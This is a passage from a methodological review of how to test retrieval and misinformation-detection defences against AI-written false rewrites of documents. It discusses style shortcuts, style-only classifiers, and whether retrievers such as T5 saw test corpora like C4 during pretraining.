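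The test can also use a different type of attack from the one used in training. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes a detector built to withstand changes in emotional tone. The paper also tests it on articles from a different dataset, and on real news rewritten in the style of tabloids and fake news rewritten in the style of CNN and *The New York Times*. The rewriting breaks the usual link between a reputable style and true content.

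### Testing for style directly

Even when a test uses a new generator, prompt and topic, all its false documents are still written by AI and all its true ones by people. Adding AI-written versions of true documents, like those in Cocktail, would break that pattern. So would adding falsehoods written by people, such as the crowd workers' passages that Pan and colleagues used. A defence that recognises only AI prose should not improve results on the human-written falsehoods.

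A classifier trained only on style features can show whether the shortcut is available. Its inputs might include sentence lengths, punctuation and the frequencies of words such as "the" and "however", but no names, numbers or technical terms. If it can separate originals from twins on topics that were not in its training data, a retriever could also use style to separate them. If it does no better than chance, a style explanation becomes less likely, although a neural network may detect patterns that a simple classifier misses.

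In a related check, Kumar and colleagues trained BERT to tell correct passages from false rewrites by their text. On Natural Questions, it rated a randomly chosen rewrite as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct passage about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. At its normal threshold, it detected only about 23% of the rewrites. The rewrites therefore had detectable but not obvious traits. BERT had access to the content as well as the style, so implausible-looking claims may have contributed to the 69%.

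A successful style classifier would prove only that a shortcut exists. To find out whether a defence uses it, an experimenter could check whether the false twins that fall furthest in the ranking also have the most recognisable style, though true twins remain the better test.

RetrieverGuard's training could also be improved by using an accurate AI rewrite of the document as the positive example, instead of a second reading of the same document. Both the positive example and the hard negative would then be AI-written, so the model couldn't use authorship to tell them apart. The rewrites would need checking, because an error in one would train the model to treat a falsehood as equivalent to the original.

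### Text the model read before fine-tuning

Test and training data can overlap even before anyone trains a defence. In the TREC health track of 2021 and 2022, the T5 rerankers may have been ranking pages that T5 had been trained on, because the track's corpus and T5's training text both came from C4.

This is a mild form of exposure because T5 was trained to fill in missing words in C4, without the track's questions or its assessors' judgments. C4 contains both correct and incorrect pages, so familiarity may have helped T5 rank both kinds, but it is much less clear that it would favour the correct ones.

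The track's 2020 edition provides a partial check. T5 can't have read its corpus, a news crawl, because T5's training text dates from April 2019. *Vera*, the paper on the system of the same name, reports that the system's best run in 2020 still beat the runner-up by 19.2 points on the main measure, a 68% improvement. Vera used pretrained models of the same general kind as T5 to rank pages and to predict whether they were helpful or harmful. In 2022, on the C4 corpus, a run combining Vera with a T5 reranker again did well, scoring 0.321 for helpful compatibility and 0.116 for harmful compatibility, according to NIST.

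Good results therefore don't require prior exposure to the pages, but this comparison can't show how much exposure helped in the later years, because the topics and corpora were different. The 2021 and 2022 data allow a closer comparison. T5 was trained on the cleaned version of C4, so the track's uncleaned corpus also contains pages that the cleaning removed. If the rerankers favoured pages that cleaning had kept over equally useful pages it had removed, exposure could be the reason, but so could quality, since cleaning removes pages for reasons such as broken or very short text.

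Exposure is a bigger concern for false twins, because it can be one-sided. The documents in BEIR have been public since at least 2021, and Stella, a newer model, may have trained on some of them, but it can't have trained on twins that Chen and Zhang generated later. If a retriever scores text it was trained on higher, it will rank the originals higher for a reason unrelated to truth. Comparing false twins with newly written true twins removes this advantage, because neither text existed when the retriever was trained. A test could also use originals published after the retriever was trained, as the news documents in NQ-UTD were for the models of its time.
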